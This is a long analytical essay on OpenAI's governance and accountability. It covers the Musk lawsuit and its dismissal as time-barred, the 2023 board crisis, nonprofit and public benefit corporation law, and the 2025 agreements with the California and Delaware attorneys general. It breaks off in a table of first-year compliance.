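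OpenAI won the ruling, but Gonzalez Rogers wrote that if a trust existed, preventing its breach would be in the public interest. She also agreed that serious and irreparable harm occurs when a nonprofit uses the public's money to fund its conversion into a for-profit. She offered an early trial on the question because of the public interest involved.

**California's refusal to join.** Musk and Shivon Zilis, another former member of the nonprofit, had also asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to authorise them as relators. His office refused in a decision served on 14 April 2025, which OpenAI's lawyers filed with the court in a *Statement of Recent Decision* (OpenAI, 2025). Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025) reported that the office did not see how the case served the state's public interest. In a letter quoted in MLex's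 *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025), the office wrote that Musk appeared to want the charitable assets for his own use, whereas a relator should generally have no personal stake. The suspicion was reasonable, since Musk had tried to buy those assets two months earlier.

Musk's lawyers asked the office to reconsider and said they might otherwise go to a state court. In June the office replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025). By the trial, Musk was asking for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust, which at least partly answered the objection about his personal stake.

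In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused to rule in OpenAI's favor without a trial, Law360 reported. Jury selection began in Oakland on 27 April. The jury was advisory, so she could consider its view but had to make the decision herself. She also planned to decide any remedies without the jury.

Jurors heard three weeks of testimony from Musk, Altman, Brockman and others, and saw documents such as Brockman's journal. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Altman and Brockman told the jury that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI, stopped funding it when they refused, and sued only after OpenAI had succeeded and he had started a competitor, xAI.

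The case depended on whether Musk had sued in time. A claim for breach of charitable trust must be brought within three years, so he had to show that the breach happened, or that he first had reason to know of it, after early August 2021. OpenAI's lawyers said he was far too late, because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company was formed in 2019. Musk's side said the breach was complete, or at least apparent to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023.

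On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The judge adopted the finding and dismissed both claims, along with the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the jury's finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

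The jury rejected Musk's account of when he could have sued. It did not decide whether his donations created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman breached it, or whether they enriched themselves unfairly. The verdict also did not settle whether the October 2025 recapitalization was lawful or fair to the charity. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said afterwards that the verdict was substantive rather than technical, and that OpenAI was a mission-driven nonprofit. The verdict was substantive in the sense that the jury rejected Musk's account, but it did not establish anything about how well OpenAI had served its mission.

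The time limit also makes it hard to sue over a change that takes years. OpenAI created the for-profit company in 2019, changed the nonprofit's purpose in 2020, and took its largest investment from Microsoft in 2023. A donor who sues after the first step may be unable to show much harm, and one who waits until the whole pattern is clear may be too late. California law gives the attorney general more time, ten years, to bring claims of this kind. The verdict alone would not stop the state from suing over the same events, but the state's 2025 agreement with OpenAI makes a suit less likely.

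The Decoder (2026) reported that Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality". According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because the case set a precedent for looting charities. Gonzalez Rogers suggested he would struggle because the dispute over timing was one of fact, and appeals courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. As of early December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a filed appeal or an appellate ruling, so her decision stands.

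### Everyone's right, two officials' decision

On paper, the public has a strong means of holding OpenAI to its mission. An attorney general can question the Foundation's directors under oath about whether they are pursuing the mission, and can ask a court to stop a transaction or recover assets. No official can use these powers to hold Meta to a mission, because Meta has no charitable purpose. Even without a lawsuit, the two states' questions may have helped persuade OpenAI to leave the nonprofit in control.

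But attorneys general decide whether to use this power. Bonta could turn down a relator, decline to reconsider, and negotiate an agreement without the consent of the people he represented. Attorneys general also have limited staff and many other duties, and few voters are likely to choose them for their record on supervising charities.

California and Delaware elect their attorneys general, but the voters are a tiny part of the public that OpenAI promises to benefit. Together the two states have around 40 million people, or about half a percent of humanity. Someone in Kenya or Brazil has as good a claim to be a beneficiary as someone in San Francisco, but can't vote for either official.

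Even a determined attorney general would find some breaches much easier to prove than others. If the Foundation sold its shares to a director at half their value, the loss would be obvious. Proving that a product launch failed to benefit all of humanity would be much harder. In its reply to the petition, OpenAI described free access to ChatGPT, financial interests for its employees and large-scale fundraising as ways of serving the mission. Each of those claims is plausible, and a purpose this broad gives a court little basis for rejecting them. An attorney general can therefore enforce the mission mainly on who gets the charity's property, and much less on how OpenAI builds AI.

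### Keeping rivals out of court

Leaving enforcement to public officials helps protect a charity from its competitors. If anyone could sue a charity for straying from its purpose, competitors could tie it up in court and make it spend its money on lawyers. OpenAI's rivals have an obvious interest in slowing it down. Meta urged Bonta in December 2024 to stop it from becoming a for-profit company, as The Markup (2025) noted. OpenAI accused Musk of a "campaign of harassment" in its reply to the petition, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that the company later asked both states to investigate him for anti-competitive behaviour. An attorney general can weigh such complaints without giving the complainant control of a lawsuit.

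Musk's case illustrates the problem, since he owned a competitor and had tried to buy the charity's assets. But a bad motive doesn't make a claim baseless. Judge Gonzalez Rogers thought the central question could go either way, and before the jury heard the case, she twice declined to dismiss it as filed too late. The trial also made public the profit-cap terms that OpenAI had kept private.

The existing rules don't really keep rivals out, either. Whether someone can sue depends on their legal connection to the charity, not their motives. Musk, a competitor, could go to trial because he had been a donor, while the San Francisco Foundation, which doesn't sell AI, could only write a letter.

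In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), one of the cases the petitioners cited, California's highest court let a minority of a college's trustees sue the majority for abandoning the college's purpose. The court reasoned that protecting charities from harassing lawsuits did not require letting only the attorney general sue, partly because the attorney general may never hear of the wrongdoing. But trustees are few and have duties of their own, so the decision offers little help to outsiders.

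Relator status could let some outsiders sue without letting everyone do so. An attorney general could authorise a charity with no competing business to sue over the Foundation's conduct, and still refuse a company like Meta. Bonta reportedly objected to Musk mainly because Musk had a personal stake. That objection would apply less strongly to such a charity, although a foundation that hoped to receive some of OpenAI's assets would not be entirely disinterested. The petitioners asked Bonta to bring the case himself rather than to let them bring it, so he never had to decide whether to authorise them.

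## Control by a nonprofit board

An attorney general supervises a charity from outside and often learns of problems only after they happen. From 2019 to October 2025, the nonprofit's directors were responsible for keeping OpenAI's business to its mission from day to day. On paper, they could put a public purpose ahead of profit more freely than the directors of an ordinary company can.

### What the board could do

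The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which managed the businesses that investors and employees had bought into. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz explain in *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI* that this put the nonprofit's board in charge of every layer of the structure, including the one in which Microsoft held a minority stake. Investors had a claim on the profits but no vote on who sat on the board.

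The businesses also had operating agreements, the contracts that set a company's internal rules. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes a clause under which the company's duty to the mission and to the OpenAI Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit." Another passage, quoted in TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* (2025), advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play once AGI existed. Unlike donors, investors could still earn many times what they put in. But an investor who had accepted those terms would have found it hard to complain later that the board had sacrificed profit.

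The board could also decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI. According to TechRepublic, Microsoft's existing licences to OpenAI's technology would then end. A few directors with no duty to Microsoft could therefore end its rights to much of the technology it had paid for.

| | Ordinary company's board | OpenAI's nonprofit board, 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | Shareholders | The existing directors |
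| Whom or what must they serve? | The company and its shareholders | The charity's purpose |
| Who can remove them? | Shareholders | A majority of the directors |
| Who can sue them for breach of duty? | Shareholders | Mainly fellow directors and an attorney general |

An ordinary board can also sometimes choose safety over profit. Courts rarely second-guess a business decision if the directors made it carefully and had no conflict of interest. But shareholders who dislike the decision can elect different directors, while no shareholders could vote out the nonprofit's board.

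OpenAI's duty to put its mission first was in a contract, and it would not carry over to the new corporation OpenAI was planning unless someone wrote it into that company's rules. Not For Private Gain pointed this out to the attorneys general in May 2025.

### A fiduciary duty to humanity

In its 2018 Charter, which the operating agreement placed above profit, OpenAI declared that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Altman had said in a 2017 interview that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to "humanity as a whole."

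A fiduciary duty normally binds someone to act with loyalty and care for a particular person or purpose. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) illustrates this with *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a New York case about two men who had developed a property together. When their lease was about to end, the landlord offered Salmon a more valuable deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court ruled that Salmon should have disclosed the offer and let Meinhard share in it. Meinhard could identify exactly what he had lost and sue for it.

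Some of this applies to humanity too. A director who enriches himself in ways that harm the mission is disloyal to everyone, whatever they want from AI. OpenAI also promises in its Charter to minimize conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.

A duty to humanity is much harder to apply when nobody is cheating. Suppose OpenAI could release a medical model a year early, which would help patients now but make a serious accident more likely. The patients and the possible victims are all part of humanity, so the directors can't use their duty to humanity to decide whom to favor. Pension trustees also serve people with competing interests, such as retirees and young workers, but a pension plan has rules about what each is owed.

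The Charter makes a more specific promise that OpenAI will stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI still decides whose values are aligned and how close the other project is.

Humanity also couldn't claim that the directors had breached their duties. Legally, the directors owed those duties to the nonprofit and its charitable purpose, and only the few people described earlier could go to court over them. The operating agreement didn't help outsiders much either, because it was a contract among the company's owners. Investors and employees were unlikely to sue because the company was making them too much money. The nonprofit could enforce the agreement, but it acted through the same directors.

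Latsonas doubts that a duty as broad as the board's duty to humanity can bind anyone. It may even leave directors freer than they would be without it. They could tell an investor who complained about wasted money that humanity came first. If a member of the public complained that the board was putting money first, they could reply that humanity needed a well-funded OpenAI. That person could not sue them.

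OpenAI gave its board this freedom partly because a board that must satisfy investors may be unable to stop a profitable but dangerous product. But the arrangement then depends on the directors. Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, argues that no contract can settle in advance whom a company should hire as chief executive or when to fire them. A board needs discretion to make these decisions, and outsiders can hardly judge whether its members have the character to use that discretion well.

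### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, the board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman as chief executive. It also removed him and Brockman as directors. Before the vote, the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, who held no equity in OpenAI. Three other directors had left earlier that year, so the four votes of Sutskever and the independent directors were enough.

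The board's public explanation was short and gave no example. OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered the board's work. Sutskever later testified that he had already been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

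Resistance began almost at once. By the next day, Luciano-Adams reported, Nadella had Microsoft's lawyers preparing papers for a new company for OpenAI's staff. Nadella told the court in 2026 that he could not get clear answers from the directors and called the episode "amateur city, as far as I was concerned" (Courthouse News). McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

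More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed, and publicly apologized for his part in the dismissal. The directors gave in, and Altman returned within five days. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, an economist; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. Microsoft gained a nonvoting observer on the board.

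At the trial, Musk's lawyer pressed Altman about his conditions for returning. California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* reports that these included removing the old board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. If so, the chief executive and the largest investor helped choose the board that would supervise the chief executive. The largest investor in an ordinary company often has a say in who joins the board, but the nonprofit was supposed to prevent this.

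The directors cited OpenAI's mission in their statement dismissing Altman. When he returned a few days later, OpenAI published his message to staff, in which he thanked the departing directors for a solution "that best serves the mission." Since the mission could be used to justify both firing Altman and rehiring him, it is not much of a guide to which decision was right.

### The review and what OpenAI published

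The settlement included an independent review. Taylor and Summers oversaw it and chose the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 the board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman, and Altman rejoined the board.

According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that the old board's public statement had accurately described its reasons for removing Altman, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion. But it also found that they had moved too fast, without warning key stakeholders, without making a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal." It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances.

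The public could not check any of this. OpenAI did not publish the investigation report, as OODAloop's *Sam Altman Rejoins OpenAI Board of Directors as Investigation Into His Ouster* (2024) noted. The summary did not describe anything Altman had told the board or withheld from it. The two directors in charge of the review had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back. A finding that he should not have returned would have been awkward for them, though that doesn't mean they were biased.

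Toner publicly explained the decision in May 2024, saying that Altman had withheld information from the board, including about the release of ChatGPT, and had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. In 2026, Mira Murati, who was chief technology officer in 2023 and briefly replaced Altman, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Altman had once told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she answered "no" when asked whether he had been telling the truth. Luciano-Adams reported that board members cited a "consistent pattern of lying" and concerns about safety protocols among their reasons for the decision.

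This is in tension with WilmerHale's finding that product safety was not the cause, though both accounts could be true. A director might think every OpenAI product safe and still want to dismiss a chief executive who misled colleagues about safety reviews. But a reader of the 2024 summary would not have guessed that safety reviews were involved.

Alongside the review, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline and added three directors. These changes could help a future board find out what is going on inside the company. Difficulty doing so had been one of the old board's main complaints. The changes did not give outsiders a right to know what the board found.

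### A lawful decision that did not last

People who agree that nonprofit control failed in November 2023 can still disagree about how it failed.

On one view, the directors did their job and were overpowered. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, scholars of nonprofit and tax law, note that most of the directors who dismissed Altman had no financial interest in the business. The directors seemed worried that they could no longer supervise him. If so, the scholars argue, the directors were fulfilling their duty to the charity. WilmerHale found that the decision was within the board's powers. The directors lost because the company depended on employees who could quit and on Microsoft, which was ready to hire those employees. Alliance for Justice's *OpenAI and the Pairing of Charities with For-Profit LLCs* similarly concludes that the board took corrective action but did not foresee how much power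 the employees had.

On the other view, the directors failed to account for their own decision. They judged Altman without hearing his side, and asked hundreds of employees, Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars, and the public to accept the decision based on a phrase about candor. They may have had good reasons to keep quiet, such as protecting people who had confided in them or avoiding a lawsuit, but their silence made it hard to win support.

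The lack of an explanation probably helps account for how quickly the staff turned against the board. It's less clear that a better explanation would have saved the decision. Employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion, nearly three times the previous year's, and the dismissal put that sale at risk. Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz remark that the protest letter would have meant more if the people who signed it had not stood to profit. Still, some may have signed out of loyalty or because they thought the company would otherwise collapse, and the letter doesn't show who signed for which reason.

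OpenAI's investors had no power to vote out the directors, yet they got the chief executive they wanted and a largely new board. A popular chief executive can also prevail over the board of an ordinary company, but its shareholders could have voted the directors out anyway, so the company's rules allow that result.

### Why a mission might drift

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (Zingales also criticized the removal of OpenAI's profit cap) have a theory of "amoral drift," which is meant to explain why companies with many small shareholders abandon social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers a high price for a clean company because it plans to make more money by polluting. Each shareholder might prefer the company to stay clean, but their few shares won't decide the outcome, so they feel little responsibility and take the money. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate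 such a bid and start polluting before it comes. Many directors also believe, wrongly according to Hart and Zingales, that the law requires them to maximize shareholder value.

The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, for instance by giving control to a charitable foundation, which is roughly what OpenAI did. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that this guarded against the wrong people. OpenAI had paid its employees partly in equity, and Microsoft had both invested in it and supplied its computing power. The chapter calls such groups "superstakeholders," who want profits as shareholders do but can also stop the company from operating. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers.

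The sums have grown since. At the 2026 trial, Sutskever estimated his stake at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). Yet he had voted to dismiss Altman, which could have cost him a fortune, so financial interest evidently doesn't determine every decision.

The chapter considers paying people partly according to safety results. But someone has to measure safety, and a board that has already drifted from its mission could choose measures that are easy to meet. Share awards usually depend on about three years of performance, while the worst dangers might take longer to appear. Another idea is for the company to borrow money that it need not repay if it meets its social goals. It could then pay staff and suppliers in cash instead of shares. Finding enough lenders who would accept those terms would be difficult, given how much AI costs.

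Tallarita, a legal scholar, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In a 2023 article quoted in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he argued that a company serious about its social purpose "must constrain the power of both investors and executives." His later essay adds that even a board free from both could stray from the mission, so somebody has to watch the board, and attorneys general are too busy to do it. He suggests that AI companies disclose as much as public companies do and give outsiders both the power and a strong incentive to enforce the mission, though he admits this may be impossible to design.

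OpenAI's history fits the theory fairly well. After 2019 it took more and more outside money, dropped its open-source commitment, proposed to end the nonprofit's control and finally removed the profit cap. But nobody can observe what an ordinary company with the same technology would have done, and the Harvard chapter describes its account of November 2023 as partly speculation. The theory also has some trouble explaining why OpenAI decided in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control after all. Pressure toward profit did not prevail in that case, although two attorneys general were pushing against it.

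### Too little control or too much

The best argument that a nonprofit's board still constrains investors comes from people who worry that it constrains them too much. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter accept that boards like OpenAI's may do too little for their mission. But they point out that in 2023 four directors nearly wiped out the investors' entire stake, and no group of investors could have outvoted them.

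Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced, over Unilever's objections, that they would stop sales by the company's Israeli licensee. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed. Unilever then gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors had wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI, where some of the most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start competitors. They may be right, but two cases are limited evidence for a general rule.

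Fried and Reiter, writing in May 2026, also think the 2025 recapitalization did little to reduce the danger to investors, because the Foundation still appoints every director of the business. Anthropic's investors had more protection at that time, because a large enough majority of them could abolish the trust that appoints directors there. OpenAI's investors have no such "kill switch."

Charities have also controlled businesses for long periods without a crisis. *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (Eldar and Orberg, 2025) lists Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex among the European companies that foundations control. Research cited in the Harvard chapter finds that such companies do fairly well financially, so nonprofit control doesn't have to end in collapse or surrender to investors. But unlike a typical brewery, OpenAI has had to raise tens of billions of dollars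 from outsiders and has depended on one of them for computing power. The same research suggests that foundations resist commercial pressure better when their directors are separate from the company's managers, but nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

The reply weakens the claim that nonprofit control was a sham, since investors in OpenAI took a risk that investors in an ordinary company do not. But limiting what investors can demand does not give the public a way to demand anything. Fried and Reiter object that OpenAI's directors can override investors without having to answer to them. The public has much the same complaint, though it never held shares.

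## The public benefit corporation and the 2025 agreements with two states

The recapitalization of October 2025 put OpenAI's business under two new sets of rules. The first came with its new legal form, the public benefit corporation (PBC), which any Delaware company can adopt. The second is a set of 20 commitments that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained from OpenAI before they agreed not to oppose the deal. A PBC has to take the public into account, but the public can't enforce that duty. The commitments require more of OpenAI, although only the two states can enforce them.

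### What Delaware law asks of any PBC

A Delaware PBC must name at least one public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, or charter. OpenAI Group's charter names OpenAI's mission. Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, quotes Anthropic's public benefit, "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity," and Google DeepMind's mission, which is very similar. But Google DeepMind belongs to an ordinary company, whose directors have no duty under a charter to pursue that mission.

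The directors of a PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. They can spend money on the public without showing that it helps shareholders, whereas directors of an ordinary Delaware company generally have to justify such spending as good for shareholders in the long run.

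The law does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest. Suppose a PBC could sell a profitable product that carries some risk to the public. One board might sell it and another might hold it back, and both could truthfully say they had balanced the interests. A court will accept either decision if the directors were well informed, had no conflict of interest, and did not choose something that no sensible person would approve. PBC status therefore permits directors to put the public first more than it requires them to.

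At least every two years, a PBC must send its shareholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit. The statement must cover the board's goals, the standards it uses to measure progress, and its assessment of how the company has done. Not For Private Gain points out that the company does not have to publish the statement. The company also does not have to have an outsider check it.

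Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares can sue over the balance. At OpenAI's May 2026 valuation of $852 billion, that would be about $17 billion of stock. If a PBC is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, so many more people could sue OpenAI Group after it goes public. But they would still be investors, who seldom sue to make their company earn less. Under Delaware law, directors also owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so someone who owns no shares and believes that OpenAI Group is neglecting humanity has no claim under this law.

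A company can also give up the status. Musk's AI company, xAI, began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, which has a similar law, and dropped the status in 2024 without needing any public official's approval. If the PBC form were all that tied OpenAI's business to its mission, its shareholders could vote to drop the status too.

### How two states changed the plan

Both attorneys general were already asking questions when OpenAI published its December 2024 plan. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had begun her review on 9 October, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. The public learned of the review from a brief she filed in Musk's lawsuit, according to Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational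 Move* (2025).

A deputy to California Attorney General Rob Bonta wrote to OpenAI on 6 December 2024 to ask how it intended to move assets out of the nonprofit. Piedmont Exedra's *California attorney general is investigating OpenAI’s conversion to a for-profit company* reported that the deputy cited the clauses that irrevocably dedicated those assets to charity.

The December plan would have weakened the officials' position. They had authority over OpenAI's business only because a charity controlled it, and the plan would have ended that control by making the nonprofit an ordinary minority shareholder. Not For Private Gain argues that only the new company's shareholders could then have sued if it ignored its mission.

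OpenAI gave up that part of the plan in May 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI did so after "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and Bonta. Jennings has an obvious interest in taking credit, but she and Bonta could sue OpenAI, unlike the civic leaders it also credited.

The May announcement did not define "control," so the nonprofit might have received only the right to appoint directors. The two offices spent another five months negotiating this.

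In September 2025, as part of their review of the restructuring, Bonta and Jennings wrote to OpenAI about harm to young users and warned that its safeguards had not been good enough. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager in California, had sued OpenAI the month before, alleging that ChatGPT had coached him on how to take his own life, as KPBS (2025) reported. The attorneys general could have written to any chatbot company about child safety, but OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to listen because it needed them not to oppose a deal on which billions of dollars of investment depended.

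OpenAI notified California of the final transaction on 10 and 13 October. Bonta's office signed its agreement on 27 October, and Jennings issued a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. On a call that day, Altman said going public was "the most likely path" for the new company, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported.

The final structure is quite different from the December plan, but it gives the nonprofit less power than it had before. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison.

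| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | Outcome in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| What does the nonprofit control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond its votes as a shareholder | The choice of directors, and safety and security decisions |
| What can attorneys general supervise? | The business, through the nonprofit | Almost nothing in the business | The nonprofit's use of its powers, and the new commitments |
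| Does the nonprofit govern AGI? | Yes | No | No |

The last row shows a power the nonprofit has lost. Microsoft's licences used to exclude AGI, so the nonprofit could have decided not to sell it at all. OpenAI Group can now sell AGI like any other product, unless the Foundation stops it on safety grounds or replaces the directors.

### The California agreement

OpenAI's promises to California are set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The parties are Attorney General Rob Bonta, on behalf of the people of California, and OpenAI's nonprofit, which also made promises about its subsidiaries. Most of the main terms are ones an ordinary company would never have to accept.

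| Paragraph | What OpenAI agreed to | Would an ordinary company face this? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors | No, shareholders elect them |
| 8 | Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | No |
| 10 and 14 | The Safety and Security Committee's chair and one other Foundation director stay off OpenAI Group's board | No |
| 11 | The committee can halt a release | No, though any board may stop a product |
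| 17 | OpenAI Group reports publicly on its mission at least once a year | No, and neither would most PBCs |
| 18 | Senior executives are available to meet the state quarterly, and Foundation directors twice a year | Rarely, outside closely supervised industries such as banking |
| 19 | The Foundation gives 21 days' notice before agreeing to certain major changes | Only for some transactions, such as large mergers |
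| 20 | The Foundation pays for the state's review of those changes | Not usually |
| 24 | A San Francisco court settles disputes | Only if it had signed a similar agreement |

Some other terms are less unusual. Stock exchanges already require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors and an independent audit committee, so paragraphs 15 and 16 would add little once OpenAI Group goes public. Paragraph 12 most clearly reflects the September warning. In it, OpenAI promises to "continue" taking measures to reduce risks to teenagers and others, but the paragraph sets no standard or deadline.

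**Control of the board.** Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. The charter also lets shareholders dismiss a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot dismiss more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

If the Foundation had 26 percent of the votes and opposed a dismissal, the other shareholders would need about 90 percent of the remaining votes. If its share fell to 15 percent, they would need about 78 percent. If they succeeded, the Foundation would still choose the replacement. Investors could therefore use this power to pressure the board, but not to take it over.

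The Foundation must also approve any change to the public benefit in OpenAI Group's charter, and must notify California first. OpenAI Group therefore can't drop its mission as easily as xAI dropped its benefit status. But the Foundation's directors may give up the Class N shares, and with them most of these protections. They would presumably have to notify the state first, because giving up the shares would change who controls the company.

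Paragraph 8 is the biggest departure from normal PBC law, which requires directors to balance several interests. On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest." OpenAI had to write this rule into the company's charter.

Suppose a new model is ready, but the safety staff want two more months to test it, and the delay would cost $1 billion in sales. The directors of an ordinary company or a normal PBC could weigh the lost sales against the risk of an accident. OpenAI Group's directors are not allowed to treat the $1 billion loss to shareholders as a reason to release the model.

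A director could still argue that the lost sales would harm the mission, which needs funding, and the agreement doesn't rule this argument out. A court would then have to decide whether the director was really thinking about humanity or about shareholders, and the same board minutes might support either view.

It is also unclear which decisions count as questions of safety and security. Releasing a dangerous model plainly counts, but lobbying against a safety law might not, and Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not expressly covering it. In most of its business, OpenAI Group is still a normal PBC whose directors balance the mission against profit.

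The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board, not the company's. Under paragraph 11, it can require safeguards or stop a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Under paragraph 9, a contract also gives the committee "an effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security.

This is a strong power for an owner to have over a company's products, but it belongs to the Foundation, not the state. Bonta cannot order the committee to stop a model, although he could argue in court that its members breached their duty by failing to act. OpenAI must send him the contract and notify him before materially changing the committee's authority. The public has seen neither the contract nor the September 2024 document that sets out the committee's powers.

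Someone who sits on the boards of both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group has two jobs that can conflict. They must advance the mission as a Foundation director, but on most questions they must balance it against profit as a director of OpenAI Group. When the Foundation reviews a decision by the company's board, they may also have to judge a decision they voted for.

The two states dealt with this only in part. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, had to stay off OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors receive. A second Foundation director had to be off the company's board within a year. Paragraph 21 requires everyone on both boards to take annual training about their duties, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. This training may help directors notice a conflict but can't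 remove it.

Paragraphs 17 and 18 require OpenAI to report to the public and meet with the attorney general's office. The report, due at least once a year, must "demonstrate" the company's progress toward its mission. OpenAI decides what to put in it, and readers who find it evasive have no right to an answer. For the meetings, the attorney general's office gets an agenda worked out beforehand and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. The office can ask questions there and has the power to sue, so the meetings come much closer to accountability in Bovens's sense, although the public doesn't learn what anyone said.

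**Notice of major changes.** The Foundation must tell California at least 21 days before it consents to any of four things:

- a change of control of OpenAI Group
- a change to the company's mission
- a charter amendment that materially weakens the Class N shares
- moving either headquarters out of California

The 21-day notice period starts only when the state has all the material facts, so OpenAI can't use it up by sending a vague letter. Bonta may hire experts to review the change, and the charitable Foundation, rather than the company, has to reimburse the state's reasonable costs. However, the state can't veto a change. If Bonta objected to a proposal, he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it. The list of changes that require notice does not include model releases.

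Disputes under the agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement contains no schedule of fines, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own once it has gone public. But a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it without anyone else's approval.

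Bonta promised not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his other rights. If OpenAI had concealed something important, he could argue that his promise no longer held.

### Delaware's parallel terms

Jennings obtained nearly the same commitments, including the rule about considering only the mission, the committee's power to halt releases, the second independent Foundation director, the yearly report and the advance notice. Her terms do not include OpenAI's promises to California about keeping its headquarters there. The California document is an agreement signed by both sides, while Delaware's is a statement by the attorney general that depends on OpenAI's commitments.

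Delaware's involvement matters because both the Foundation and OpenAI Group are Delaware corporations, so its law determines what their directors owe.

Having two supervisors also makes oversight less dependent on either one. If a new attorney general in one state lost interest in OpenAI, or became too friendly with it, the other could still act. The arrangement helps less if each office assumes the other is watching.

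### The first year

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the commitments one by one. The group had opposed the restructuring, but it gave OpenAI credit where it thought the company deserved it.

| Verdict | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation still appoints directors; the Charter is still published |
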